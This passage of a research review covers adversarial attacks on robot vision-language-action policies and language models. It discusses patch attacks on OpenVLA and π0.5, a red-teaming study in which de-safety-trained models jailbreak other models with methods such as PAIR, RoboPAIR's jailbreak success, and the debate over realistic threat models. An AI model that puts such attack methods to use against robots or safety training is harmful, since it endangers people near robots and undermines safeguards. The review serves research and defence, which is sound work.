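Memorisation does not necessarily explain why patches work. It could even protect a robot, since an arm that reaches for a remembered place depends less on what it sees. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy that computes its movements from a list of detected objects and their positions. When its developers tampered with the list, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% in the original layouts and to 3% in layouts where objects had changed places. The policy relies less on memory, so it fails when its information about the objects is wrong. An adversarial patch could introduce such errors by fooling the object detector, although these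 tests altered the list directly.

One could test this directly by computing patches on π0.5 before and after the training with varied demonstrations, with equal effort each time. If excess failure fell from 99% to 40%, memorisation would explain much of the patches' success. If it stayed at 99%, the sceptics would need another reason to expect capable robots to resist them.

### Larger vision and language models

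Researchers have compared far more vision models than robot policies. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, showed altered pictures to 36 image classifiers and counted how many correct answers became wrong. They made the alterations, which included noise, coloured geometric masks and pasted objects, without using any classifier's weights. Ten times as much training data reduced the attack success rate by about 3 percentage points on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.

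Their fitted line for training data is

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

This gives 36% for the smallest dataset (1.2 million images) and 23% for the largest (22 billion). Even that modest gain is partly due to model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

The best result, 10.3%, came from a DINOv2 model, and the larger SigLIP models were close behind. OpenVLA's two encoders come from these families, which are among the most robust in the study, yet patches computed from OpenVLA's weights can make it fail every attempt. Resistance to unoptimised changes improves with scale, but it is a poor guide to resistance against computed ones.

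For attacks through language, capability matters much more. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to persuade other models to answer harmful requests. They removed the refusal training from 22 open models, used these as attackers, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked. One of their four methods was PAIR, the chatbot attack from which RoboPAIR developed.

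Success depended on the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, and logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)), the median trend across targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79

An attacker that scores 60% would succeed on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 60%, and 8% against one that scores 80%. But if the attacker switches to a model that also scores 80%, the success rate returns to 31%. RoboPAIR's 100% success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o is therefore a poor estimate of how well it would work against a 2026 planner. It may still work if the attacker's model has improved as much as the planner.

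The trend is an average over models that had also received safety training, so it doesn't show that capability alone protects a model. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training. A policy such as OpenVLA, which only produces movements, has no trained refusals to test, so the sceptics are right that attacks on it can't show how to get past refusals. The trend also covers only attacks in ordinary language, and Panfilov and colleagues note that attacks computed from a model's weights are typically more effective.

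A low attack success rate can be misleading when the model is weak. Earlier work cited by Panfilov and colleagues found that weak models often fail to produce harmful answers because they lack the ability. Clumsy robot arms can fail at harmful tasks for the same reason.

### The dispute over artificial threats

Even if a weakness persists, an attacker may have no reason to use it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defending image classifiers studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They mainly criticised work on defences against changes too small for a person to notice, and could not find a convincing case in which a real attacker would need such changes. They also compared altering a stop sign, which takes skill and may not fool the car, with knocking it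 over, which anyone can do and which stops any car from reading it.

Someone who can lay a card with an adversarial patch beside the pot can also take the pot or throw a cloth over the camera, so the card is useful to an attacker only if it does something the cloth can't. It might look harmless, misdirect the arm instead of stopping it, or work in places the attacker never visits, for example on the side of a parcel that passes through 50 warehouses. Patch studies mostly count failed tasks, which the cloth would also cause. They would be more useful to a warehouse owner if they measured collisions, dropped objects or how long staff took to notice the card.

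*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists three common reasons to study robustness, and defence against a real attacker is only one of them. Another is that robustness measures progress separately from ordinary performance, since a system more accurate than people can still do no better than guessing when an attacker chooses its inputs. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempted research with such aims from their criticism, so the two papers, which share Ian Goodfellow as an author, are compatible. A patch study can therefore be good research on how a policy finds a pot, even if it is weak evidence that anyone will attack robots in a warehouse.

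Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, based a similar criticism on what attackers do. They found abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give defences against computed attacks a low priority. The Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots are open to such simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to network intrusion detection software, which outsiders can neither inspect nor freely query. A robot in a public place is a little more exposed, because anyone nearby can watch how it reacts to a card.

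Attackers' past behavior is weaker evidence of what they will do once makers have closed the simple routes. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that all six of the most studied kinds of attack are relevant in practice, but that researchers often assume more access than attackers would have. White-box patches, for example, require access to a model's internals, which someone attacking a closed robot would lack.

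Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many attacks are so unlikely, or so easy to stop by other means, that making the model robust isn't worth the cost. For a robot arm, a fence or an independent force limit may prevent an injury more cheaply than retraining. Their 2023 preprint also describes attacks that academics carried out on real products without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to carry them out. The altered speed signs that fooled a production car arguably belong in this group. Raff and colleagues see a separate value in laboratory tests that reveal what models can and cannot do.

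Rando and colleagues argue instead that security problems with language models have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. People disagree about which answers are harmful, an attacker can type anything, and companies change closed models without notice. By these standards, patches on open robot policies are an unusually well-defined problem. The robot either puts the eggplant in the pot or doesn't, the patch covers a fixed share of the image, and the downloaded weights stay the same. Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for attack research, finding real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and want each paper to state which it serves. They recommend small, well-defined problems for advancing understanding. Most experiments on OpenVLA fit that description, but papers that present them as warnings about commercial robots need further evidence about access, motive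 and harm.

### What is likely to last

The findings from open policies will probably age at very different rates.

| Kind of finding | Example | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement methods | Excess failure, matched control patches | Long, whatever design robots use |
| Kinds of weakness | Computed patterns near the target, text that a planner obeys | Several generations, but varied training may remove some |
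| Particular patches | A card computed on OpenVLA | Often only until the weights change |
| Success rates | 99.3% excess failure on π0.5 | Valid only for the model and conditions tested |

Measurement methods should still apply to more capable robots because they don't depend on how a robot works. Excess failure, for example, is as meaningful for a humanoid with a 552-billion-parameter model as it is for Octo.

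Weaknesses that come from memorised scenes look the least likely to last, since targeted demonstrations already reduce them. Vulnerability to damaged camera images should last longer, because glare removes information that no policy can recover without another sensor. Vulnerability to computed patterns falls somewhere in between. These patterns have worked on every generation of open policy described here, but researchers have tested few policies trained to resist them.

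Some defences may carry over. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* trained policies to resist patches on some tasks, then added the resulting change in weights to the vision encoders of policies for other tasks. On a real arm, this raised the average task success rate under printed adversarial patches from 20.3% to 45.8% without attack training on the new tasks, though more than half of the attempts still failed. A maker could apply the same method to a closed policy.

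Other defences work only because the policy is limited. In the tests of reworded instructions, replacing each instruction with the nearest one from a list of known tasks cut steering on π0.5 from 95.1% to 7.4%. This defence suits a robot with ten tasks, but a household robot that accepts any request has no such list. Its maker would have to rely on something closer to spelling correction, which left steering at 31.8%.

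A patch can stop working when a company updates its robot, as the failure of patches made for π0 to work on π0.5 suggests. The main exception is a robot with a frozen public encoder, because updating the action head would not change the features that the patch was computed against.

Success rates become outdated soonest. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) tested ten VLAs from eight families and varied conditions such as the target's position and harmless extra words in the instruction. As its title indicates, a success rate depends on the test conditions as well as the model. The same applies to attack success rates, as M-Attack's changing results on successive OpenAI and Anthropic models showed. Anyone quoting such a rate for a robot should give the model's version, the tasks, the position of the patch and the date of the test.
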